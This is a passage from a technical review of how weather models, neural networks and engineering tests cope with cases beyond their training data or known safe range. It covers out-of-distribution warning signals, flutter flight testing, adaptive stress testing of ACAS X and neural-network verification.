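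Much of the physics-based ensemble's difficulty with records arose because its forecasts of surface temperature were too similar to one another, a problem it also had in ordinary weather. A standard statistical correction, fitted to earlier years, reduced the share of records that exceeded every forecast to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the error in its probabilities was still larger than the AI models'.

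Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles over land in 2022 and raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps measured in local standard deviations of the yearly extremes. Their score compares the whole range of forecasts above the threshold with the outcome, and includes false alarms. With the threshold at the old record, the AI models' error for heat two days ahead was 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. With the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, it was 55–62% lower.

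The AI models' growing advantage for heat comes mainly from giving low probabilities when extreme heat did not occur, so it is weak evidence against a soft cap. Only 28 cases in the year passed the highest threshold, and the physics-based ensemble gave such heat about eight times as much total probability as its frequency justified. In those 28 cases, FGN's error was 18% higher than the physics-based ensemble's.

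The results for cold are better evidence that AI models can handle records broken by a wide margin. There were 203 cases at the highest threshold, and two days ahead all four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble on the part of the score that comes from those cases. FGN's average error on them was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the ensemble. For wind, three of the AI models beat the ensemble at the old record, but only one still did at the highest threshold ten days ahead.

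### Which data count as the truth

Which model appears more accurate can depend on the data used to check the forecasts. ERA5 and the starting conditions of ECMWF's current forecasts are both estimates of the same weather, made with different versions of ECMWF's physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting conditions, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models had a clear advantage when checked against the starting conditions, but an inconsistent one when checked against ERA5. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7–19% for records at lead times of three to three and a half days.

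Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the 2020 comparison between single forecasts, on a coarser grid. For record heat and cold two days ahead, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were checked against ECMWF's starting conditions. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of checking the networks against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting conditions. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the networks against either dataset, so Zhang and colleagues' finding is firmer for wind than for temperature.

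Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because they learn from the same historical data. But on heat and cold in 2022, AI ensembles did no worse overall than the physics-based ensemble and usually did better. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing such models itself.

The ensemble results are consistent with the experiment with missing cyclones, because a local record is usually new only for that location. A temperature that would break the record in London is ordinary in Baghdad, so the training data of a global network include it many times, though perhaps in a different weather pattern. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same point about their thresholds. Wessel and colleagues likewise say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. The results show that any such limits did not make the AI forecasts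 of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Studies also seem to disagree because a model can forecast a cyclone's position well but its strength poorly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN and GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. They turned the predicted positions for each storm into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast for 78%. FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. But both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

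These results fit the retraining experiment well. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare, so even the FourCastNet version trained without strong tropical storms predicted the paths about as well as the others. The rarity of strong storms matters instead for predicting their strength. The benchmark also kept strong storms in FGN's training data, so it tested new years rather than a new intensity.

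In a review of 73 studies, Messori and colleagues found that AI models mostly predicted cyclone tracks and temperature extremes better, while physics-based models tended to predict the intensity of events better. They also concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, but few of the studies they reviewed tested AI ensembles.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A typhoon can therefore be a rare case for a track forecast even when its peak wind is ordinary.

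### Generating storms larger than any in training

StormGen, a model trained on ten years of rainfall in southeast Texas, seems to contradict the finding that networks cannot go beyond the intensities in their training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built it to generate many possible versions of a rainstorm from its opening hours, so that engineers can test flood defences against more than the few storms on record (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026).

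In the hardest test of StormGen, the researchers held out the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They gave StormGen the beginning of each storm and generated 32 continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, StormGen produced storms lasting 32 to 96 hours, while the available record of Harvey covers 71 hours.

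This is good evidence that the network can produce storms beyond its training range, but it did not test forecasting as the cyclone experiment did. The researchers told StormGen to generate a storm from the extreme class, which they had defined using the training data. A forecaster who sees only the first hour of rain does not know that the storm will be extreme, and the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms failed to predict this. The boundary of the training range was set on combinations of properties, so a removed storm may have had a duration or a peak that, taken alone, was within that range. Tsao and colleagues recommend treating the generated storms as scenarios rather than as extra years of record, because the number of generated storms of a given size does not show how often such storms occur.

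### Variables that stay in range as the climate warms

Climate change makes the problem of unprecedented intensity harder to avoid, because the warmest places move into conditions that exist nowhere in the present climate. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated a 2017 California storm under past and future climates. Compared with a physics-based model, two of the trained networks lost almost all of the effect of the future climate within 24 hours.

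O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Parameterize Moist Convection*, had already found this problem in one component of a climate model. They trained a random forest to replace the formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. A forest trained only on the cooler climate worked in that climate, but the climate model using it did not capture the change to a warmer one. A forest trained only on the warmer climate did capture the difference between the two. The middle latitudes of the warmer climate resemble the tropics of the cooler one, so the warmer climate provided examples for every part of the cooler climate. The cooler climate provided no examples of conditions like those in the warmer tropics.

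Knowledge of the physical mechanism can help a network handle a climate warmer than the one it was trained on. Near sea level, air can hold about 22.5 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 27°C and about 28.4 at 31°C, so a network that takes the amount of vapour as its input will receive values outside its training range in a warmer climate. The network can instead take relative humidity, which is the amount of vapour divided by the maximum the air can hold. Clouds form as relative humidity approaches 100%, and saturated air is at 100% at either temperature.

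Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, rescaled their networks' inputs by replacing the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of buoyancy. Buoyancy describes how strongly the heavier air around a rising parcel of air would push it upwards. The rescaled inputs have similar ranges in cold and warm climates, and their relation to convection changes much less than that of the original inputs. Networks trained on them stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in data from three atmospheric models.

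The airspeed dial is a valid guide to stalling at any height for the same reason, which is that someone who knows the physics has converted a new intensity into a familiar value. The method depends on choosing the right variables, and comparing the distributions of the inputs is not enough to confirm the choice, because two climates can have the same range of relative humidity and still differ in something else that affects clouds. Beucler and colleagues also tested the networks mainly on stored data, whereas in a running climate model a network's small errors change its later inputs, which can take it out of range again.

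### Leaving the extrapolation to the equations

Engineers and governments also need to know how often an extreme event will happen. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) studied this using PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model fast enough to simulate tens of thousands of summers. They trained a network on 100 years of PlaSim's weather and used it to generate 50,000 summers. The network misjudged the frequency even of heatwaves that occur about once a decade. Its estimate for once-in-2,000-year heatwaves in France was right, but only because the curve of its wrong estimates happened to cross the correct curve at that point.

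The researchers then used the network only to help choose which PlaSim simulations to continue. They started 400 simulations and paused them at regular intervals. At each pause, the network forecast which ones were heading for a heatwave. The researchers copied those, stopped some of the others, and recorded the copying so they could calculate the true probabilities afterwards. These 400 simulations gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while the same number of ordinary simulations was reliable only up to about once in 50 years.

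The network's forecasts only decide which simulations to continue, and PlaSim's equations produce every heatwave that the researchers count. A poor forecast therefore wastes computing time without biasing the estimated frequencies. AI weather models could also be trained on the simulated heatwaves, which would give them examples of a strength missing from the historical record. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both suggest adding such simulated extremes to the training data. The estimated frequencies are correct for PlaSim, but Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well its rarest heatwaves match those of the real atmosphere.

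## Warning signals that a new case lies outside the range

A test on held-out conditions gives the average error over a block of cases, but someone using the model has to decide whether to trust its prediction for a single new case, usually without knowing the correct answer. Some warning signals measure how far the case lies from the training data, and others measure how uncertain or inconsistent the model's answers are. Probes of a network's internal activity can also provide a signal, but most need training on cases with known outcomes.

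### Leverage

The oldest of these signals comes from regression. For a straight line fitted to n points, the leverage of a new input x is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − m)²/S,

where m is the average of the training inputs and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. For ten points at x = 1 to 10, m is 5.5 and S is 82.5, so h(x) = 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5. The average leverage of the training points is always p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients (2 for a line). A customary cutoff is three times that average, which is 0.6 here. Leverage passes it at about x = 11.9 on one side and x = −0.9 on the other.

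If the true relation is a straight line and the measurements have random noise of variance σ², then the height of the fitted line at x has variance h(x)σ². The leverage h(x) therefore measures how strongly noise in the data could have moved the line at that point. Its formula contains no y values, so it cannot show whether a straight line was the right shape. If the ten measurements lie exactly on y = x², for example, the best line through them is y = 11x − 22. If they had lain on that line instead, the fitted line and all the leverages would be the same.

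| x | Leverage | Error if the truth is the line | Error if the truth is x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0 | 12 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0 | 22 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0 | 34 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 0 | 202 |

No warning appears at x = 11, although the error on the curve is already almost twice the largest error at any training point. At x = 20 the warning is equally strong in both cases, even though the prediction is perfect in one of them.

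Leverage also measures distance from the centre of the data, and there may be no data near the centre. If five points lie at 1 to 5 and five at 16 to 20, leverage is lowest at 10.5, in the middle of the gap. Leverage accounts only for recorded variables. If altitude was not recorded, an ordinary speed of 70 m/s still has low leverage at 11 km, where the pilot's sea-level rule fails.

### Domains declared by a model's makers

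Regulators sometimes accept a calculated toxicity in place of a laboratory test. The models used for this, called structure–activity relationships, predict what a chemical does from its structure. OECD member countries agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), which list five things such a model should have: a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

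The applicability domain is the range of chemical structures and predicted values within which the model has a given reliability. Leverage is one way to set its boundary. Slides from CADASTER, a European project on chemical risk, use "distance to model" for any number that measures how reliable a prediction is for a particular compound, and define the domain as all molecules whose distance is below some threshold. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a guide for regulators, does not prescribe a method, since several are valid.

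Under the framework, assessors should disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the model's domain unless there is a good justification, such as when the experiment cannot be done but a number is still needed. Near the edge, the decision depends on further checks, such as how well the model did on similar substances. Assessors make these checks inside the domain too, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction there.

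A declared domain can include knowledge that a measure of distance from the training data does not. If the developers know that the model fails for a certain class of chemicals, they can exclude that class even when its measured properties are within the training range. But they also choose how wide the domain is, and the OECD notes that a narrower domain generally gives better performance figures. A regulator who compares two models by their scores therefore has to compare their domains as well.

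Makers of environmental maps have a similar problem. They train a model on field samples and then predict a value for every square of a map, including deserts and mountains where nobody took samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking an "area of applicability" on the map:

1. Put all the input variables on a common scale, and weight each one by its importance to the model.
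2. Measure the distance from each square to the most similar training sample, and divide it by the average distance between training samples.
3. Calculate the same index for the training samples themselves, comparing each one only with samples from other held-out groups.
4. Take the highest of these values, ignoring outliers, as the cutoff for the map.

Within the model's area of applicability, the average error from the held-out groups should be a fair guide to the error on new cases. The distance between a new case and the training data is weighted by each variable's importance to the model, so a variable that the model ignores, like the colour of a pendulum, adds nothing. However, the weights come from the same training data, so a variable that hardly varied among the samples will look unimportant, even if it dominates in a new setting such as a desert.

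### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process gives each prediction its own standard deviation. It treats the unknown function as random and assumes that nearby inputs have similar values. Suppose s is the standard deviation before any measurement and ℓ is the distance over which values stay similar. After one exact measurement, a common version gives a standard deviation of

s√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

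at a distance d from it. This is 0.47s at half of ℓ, 0.80s at ℓ and 0.99s at twice ℓ.

The uncertainty then stays at s however far away the input is, but the error can keep growing. Once s and ℓ are fixed, the measured values no longer affect the standard deviation, so, like leverage, it measures distance. An ℓ estimated from smooth data in one regime will be far too long near a threshold such as the speed at which shock waves form.

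Neural networks have no such formula, so developers often train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network, each from a different random start, and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. They hope the copies will agree where the training data constrain them and disagree elsewhere. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates how an uncertainty estimate should behave with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. The model's uncertainty grows on both sides of that range.

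Ensembles don't always behave this way. When Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble on 1/r² and tested it at unseen distances, the networks' disagreement was only 9% of their error. The networks extrapolated in straight lines that ran in much the same direction, so they were wrong together, as the three weather networks often were on record-breaking events.

### Confidence and guaranteed margins

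For a classifier, the easiest signal to obtain is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Hein and colleagues proved that in ordinary ReLU networks this probability approaches 100% far from the training data. It can also miss unfamiliar inputs that are less extreme. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. When they set the warning threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

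Conformal prediction adds a margin of error with a mathematical guarantee to any model. The user sets aside cases with known answers, say 99, that were not used in training, and sorts the model's errors on them by size. For a margin that should hold 90% of the time, the user takes the 90th smallest error and applies it above and below every new prediction. If the new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being within the margin.

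This argument holds for any model, but only if the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A shift in the inputs violates this condition. For the earlier straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 0.5, a margin of 0.030 covers 90% of new cases in that range. Between 0.5 and 1, the line's error is at least 0.041, so the same margin covers none of them.

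Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to restore the guarantee when the inputs have shifted but the relation between inputs and answers has not. They give more weight to set-aside cases of kinds that are more common in the new setting. The user has to know or estimate how much more common they are. In the example, no set-aside case has x above 0.5, so the method would return an infinitely wide margin, which is a correct warning but doesn't show how large the error is.

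### Distance is not error

A signal based only on distance from the data can raise a false alarm about a correct law, such as the full lift formula, which holds far from all the data. It can also miss the failure of a wrong law right beside the data, such as the one in the Ariane software.

Rocha and colleagues measured this with the function sin(x² + y²), which forms circular ripples around a centre. The training data were 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and the new queries were between 2.2 and 4 units away. The training data cover values of x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats every 2π (about 6.28). Subtracting one or two whole periods brings 56.3% of the queries into that range, where the data already show the answer. These include a query at a distance of 3.9 but not one at 2.3, just outside the data.

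These answerable queries were farther from the data than the rest, averaging 1.16 units from the nearest training point compared with 0.82. An ensemble of six networks also disagreed more on them. Distance identified the answerable queries with an AUROC of 0.69, and disagreement did so with an AUROC of 0.67. Abstaining on the most distant queries, or on those with the most disagreement, would therefore have excluded a disproportionate share of the queries that the data could answer.

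However, these queries are answerable only to someone who has found the law. The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on the answerable queries and 4.21 on the others, so anyone relying on it would have been right to abstain on both. The distance warning was false only for a method that searched through formulas and recovered sin(x² + y²). With that formula, the error on the answerable queries was practically zero. The answerable 56.3% includes only queries that the data and the period together determine, so anyone who trusts the whole formula can calculate the remaining 43.7% as well.

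The fit to the training data also indicated whether the search had succeeded. The correct formula's squared error on those data was about thirty orders of magnitude smaller than that of its best rival. When the researchers removed the sine from the permitted operations, the search returned a wrong formula that fit visibly poorly. A formula's fit relative to its rivals is therefore a better guide here than a new case's distance from the training data. Such a large gap is possible only when the measurements contain almost no noise and the permitted operations include the right one, and few practical problems meet both conditions.

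### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a detector can learn from familiar data alone to recognise anything else. The detector must sort familiar cases into known classes and put all others into one extra class. Detection is learnable if some training procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the number of familiar examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration.

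If every combination of familiar and new cases is allowed, detection is provably not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules make the same split between familiar and new. The obstacle is that familiar and new cases can overlap. Suppose familiar cases are spread evenly from 0 to 2 on some scale and new ones from 1 to 3. When new cases make up 10% of the total, the best rule treats everything between 1 and 2 as familiar and errs 5% of the time. When they make up 90%, the best rule treats that range as new and also errs 5% of the time. A procedure that learns only from familiar data cannot distinguish these situations, so it returns the same rule in both. Whichever of the two rules it returns, the error is 45% in one of the situations.

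Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are too many possible photographs for the guarantee to be useful in practice. The results are more encouraging when the familiar data can come from only a few known distributions, or when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. The researchers conclude that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere.

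These results depend on how success is defined. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for detectors that need no cutoff because they only rank cases from most to least familiar, with the rankings scored by AUROC. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that a single convergence rate hold in every situation, and several of the negative results become positive. The developer then has a method that works given enough examples, but may not know how many that is.

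### A different question from the one the user asked

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors fail for a more basic reason than a shortage of data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs, but its training does not require it to learn those that separate either from an aeroplane. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard measure of distance in the network's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

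To see how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. On a difficult set of new classes, even this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 with features from a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it. Keeping only the most relevant features improved the distance measure by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the relevant features differed from one set of new images to another.

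Low confidence can also occur on familiar cases. A classifier may assign low confidence to its label for a photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp, even though such photographs are common in its training data. Ensembles and related methods aim to measure a different uncertainty, about which model is correct. Training on more images of the same kinds reduces this uncertainty, even though images of other kinds remain just as unfamiliar. In one experiment with a method of this kind, detection of unfamiliar images became worse as the training set grew.

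A model of how common each input is among familiar cases is not enough to identify new ones. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new values follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density. But if familiar and new cases are equally common, a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely to be new as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as new. This difference depends on the distribution of new cases, which a model of the familiar data does not include.

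Developers can train a model on examples of what to reject, but these help mainly with similar cases. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Training a different network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images improved its detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy by over 10% on altered images of the classes it knew.

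That last result shows that detecting a shift and coping with one are competing aims. A hospital wants a model that reads scans from a new machine correctly, and an alarm on every such scan would make the model useless. The criticism is therefore strongest for new classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them and gets every undetected case wrong. When only the style of the input has changed, a detector that is poor at identifying the source of a case may still be useful if its warnings coincide with the model's mistakes.

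### One long step against two short ones

Another warning signal comes from checking a prediction against a property that the correct answer must have. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, do this for networks that replace slow physical simulations. Their networks take the current state of a system and a length of time T, and predict the state after T in a single step. The same network can also cover T in two steps of T/2, using its first prediction as the starting point for the second. In the real system both routes lead to the same state, so a difference between the two predictions is a sign of error.

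A model can predict the state after time T by two routes, either in one step or in two successive steps of T/2. Suppose the true dynamics magnify a small difference in the starting state at most L times over T/2. If each of the three predictions is within ε of the truth for its own starting state, the two routes can differ by at most (2 + L)ε. With L = 2, a difference of 4 units therefore proves that at least one prediction is wrong by 1 unit or more. But the two routes can also agree when both are wrong. A network that always returns the starting state unchanged passes the test, and networks that Lakshmanan and Chopra trained only to make the two routes agree learned to do this.

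They therefore trained on the results of conventional simulations and used the comparison only as a warning signal. They tested it on a chemical reaction with moving fronts, a gas flow with shock waves and a ball bouncing in a box. Across 54 combinations of system, time step and test conditions, many of them outside the training range, the signal picked out the worst errors better than chance in 53, with a median AUROC of 0.76. Under ordinary test conditions its AUROC averaged 0.82, compared with 0.77 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.69 for a version of conformal prediction whose margins vary from case to case.

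In ordinary conditions at the longest time step, handing the quarter of cases with the strongest warnings to the conventional simulation reduced the average error by 43–52%, whereas handing over a random quarter would have reduced it by about 25%.

The check failed only on the bouncing ball, when its bounciness and the strength of gravity were far outside the training range. The AUROC then fell to 0.44. Lakshmanan and Chopra explain that the errors came from miscounting collisions with the walls, which had little to do with the length of the step. No check of this kind would catch the error of a network that has learned exactly how objects fall on Earth and is then applied to the Moon. The network would predict the same fall whether it took one step or two, and both predictions would be wrong.

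### Listing the combinations that training never covered

If the model's structure is known, it may be possible to list the gaps in its training before any new case arrives. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) demonstrates this on a small artificial task. Each case has 16 yes-or-no inputs in four known groups. One module reduces each group to a single yes or no, and a final module assigns a label to each of the 16 possible combinations of those four results. After training, one can count how many training examples produced each combination. If none did, the label for that combination is a guess, even if each of the four results was common in training on its own.

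The researchers removed 1, 2, 4 or 6 of the 16 combinations from training and also gave 10% of the training labels the wrong value. Accuracy stayed at 99–100% on the remaining combinations but was 35%, 35%, 56% and 49%, respectively, on the missing ones. A test set without those combinations would not have shown this drop, whereas the count needed no test cases.

Going by the published uncertainty scores, the count found every missing combination when one or two were missing, but on average only about 2.7 when four were missing and about 3.8 when six were. This is probably because the trained modules assign each example to a combination. If a module has learned its group wrongly, some examples count towards a combination that is actually missing.

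The method also works only if someone knows the correct grouping and the table is short enough to fill. With 40 results instead of four, the final table would have about a trillion entries, almost all of them empty. The list cannot include a variable that the model lacks.

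## Searching for the boundary of safe operation

Engineers can use a warning signal to check each new case as it arrives, but when a failure could destroy an aircraft, they look for the limit of safe operation beforehand. They can approach it in small steps, search a simulator for failures, or prove that no input in a given region causes a failure.

### Approaching the limit in flight

The wings and tail of an aircraft bend and twist slightly as it flies, and the air normally damps these vibrations. Above a certain speed, the air can instead feed energy into them until the structure breaks. This is called flutter. Fast aircraft are the most susceptible, but Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, notes that flutter has occurred at 55 miles per hour on home-built aircraft.

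Early test pilots simply flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe introduced a more cautious method, which was to vibrate the aircraft at one speed, measure how strongly it responded, and then repeat the test slightly faster. Engineers now follow a similar procedure to expand an aircraft's flight envelope, the set of speeds, heights and loads at which it may fly:

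1. Fly at a speed known to be safe and shake the structure.
2. Measure the damping, which describes how quickly the vibration dies away.
3. Extend the trend in damping to the next speed.
4. Fly at that speed if the forecast is well above zero, and go further only if the new measurement agrees with the forecast.

Engineers express damping as a percentage of the smallest amount that would prevent the structure from oscillating. With 6% damping, each swing is about 31% smaller than the one before, and with 3% it is about 17% smaller. At zero damping the vibration never dies out, and with negative damping it grows.

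Suppose an aircraft has the damping shown here, and the test team fits a straight line to the first four measurements.

| Speed (knots) | Straight line | Actual damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 350 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 400 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 450 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 460 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 470 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 480 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 490 | 2.2% | −0.6% |

The line reaches zero at 600 knots. Tech Briefs describes a 15% margin for error in setting the envelope, which here would give a limit of about 520 knots. But the aircraft begins to flutter just below 490. If the team continues in steps of 50 knots, it will go from 450 to 500 with a forecast of 2.0% and may lose the aircraft.

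Steps of 10 knots give the team a chance to stop in time. The gap of 0.1 percentage points at 470 knots could easily be measurement error, but the gap of 0.5 at 480 is a good reason to stop. A new line fitted to the last two points would still reach zero at about 512 knots, more than 20 knots too high. At 490 knots, a vibration of 10 cycles per second would double in size in less than two seconds.

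Kehoe cites this kind of abrupt change as one reason flutter testing is still hazardous. Pilots also have to fly close to the flutter speed before they can detect any sign of flutter.

Knowing the mechanism can improve the forecast. The flutterometer combines flight measurements with a theoretical model of the aircraft to calculate how much faster it can safely fly. Tech Briefs contrasts this method with "traditional, but unreliable, damping trends". The Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin combines the frequencies and damping of two vibrations into one quantity, which usually changes more steadily with speed than damping alone.

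Measurements can mislead if the aircraft is shaken too weakly. In a 1950s test, a pilot's sharp rudder movements did not set off flutter, but small rockets fixed to the aircraft set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 the Transavia PL12/T-400 showed no flutter when shaken by control movements and ordinary turbulence, but its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently on a later flight in rough weather.

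Flight tests use the real aircraft, so they do not depend on an accurate simulator. But they cover only the loads and disturbances that the testers tried. Kehoe notes that certain combinations of equipment carried under the wings of the F-16, F-18 and F-111 cause oscillations, and that a military aircraft can carry many different combinations.

### Searching a simulator for the most likely failure

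Engineers test aircraft collision-avoidance systems in simulators because they can't fly real aircraft closer together until they collide. A good system fails so rarely that random simulations may never produce a failure, so adaptive stress testing searches for one.

Finding just any failure is not very useful, because one almost always exists. An oncoming car can swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment, and no automated driving system could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. They choose disturbances x₀, x₁, and so on to maximise

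p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E.

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, x_t is a disturbance such as a gust or a pilot's turn, and p is how probable that disturbance is in that state. E is the set of failures, and T is the last step.

Suppose one path to a collision needs two ordinary actions with a probability of 0.5 each and one violent manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001. Its total probability is 0.00025. Another path needs three mildly unusual actions with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives 0.001. The search should return the second path, which is four times as likely even though it contains no violent manoeuvre.

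To find such paths, the researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), which is lower for less likely disturbances. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end, the program receives a large reward if a failure occurred. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. A near miss therefore scores better than a wide one, so the program can improve before it finds a failure.

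Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Because they had only the compiled software and could not see its internal state, the search chose the seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random events. The researchers could replay any failure by reusing its seeds. They counted a near collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

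The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The researchers started from situations likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose unfavourable events, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

In one case, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft exchanged instructions in pairs, and each received conflicting instructions from the other two. The system told all three to hold the same vertical speed, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

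The researchers also looked for cases in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 such paths. When they searched for cases in which only TCAS failed, they found 39. This fits large simulation studies, in which ACAS X had a 17–54% lower risk of near collision than TCAS. A search of this kind can show where the safer system is still weaker. In some of the 28 paths, for example, ACAS X gave its warning later than TCAS did. Warning later reduces unnecessary alerts, so correcting this weakness could increase them.

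*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a deep neural network found failures that were more likely to occur, and did so more efficiently, than the tree search that Lee and colleagues used. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) tested a system that plans aircraft routes and found a curved path that continued about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) past its intended end.

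A failure found this way is a definite failure of the simulated system, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that none exists. The results also depend on the simulator. In the ACAS X tests, sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a noisy sensor or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. The simulator also left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than it predicts.

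### Proving that a region contains no failures

Formal verification can show that a network never fails within a chosen region, even though the region contains infinitely many inputs. An engineer specifies the region and a property the output should have. A program then searches the region for an input whose output violates the property. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

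A very small network shows how such a proof works. Suppose its output is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and we want to prove that y is never above 1 for any x from 0 to 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Bounding them separately therefore shows only that y is at most 2, which is too loose. But if we split the range at x = 1, we can prove the property for every input in it by checking two cases. When x is at most 1, the second ReLU gives zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. When x is above 1, both ReLUs are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

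A larger network has many more cases. With 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. Their program avoids most of the splitting by calculating bounds that show many ReLUs can only be active or only inactive in the region. It splits on the others only when simpler adjustments keep failing. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

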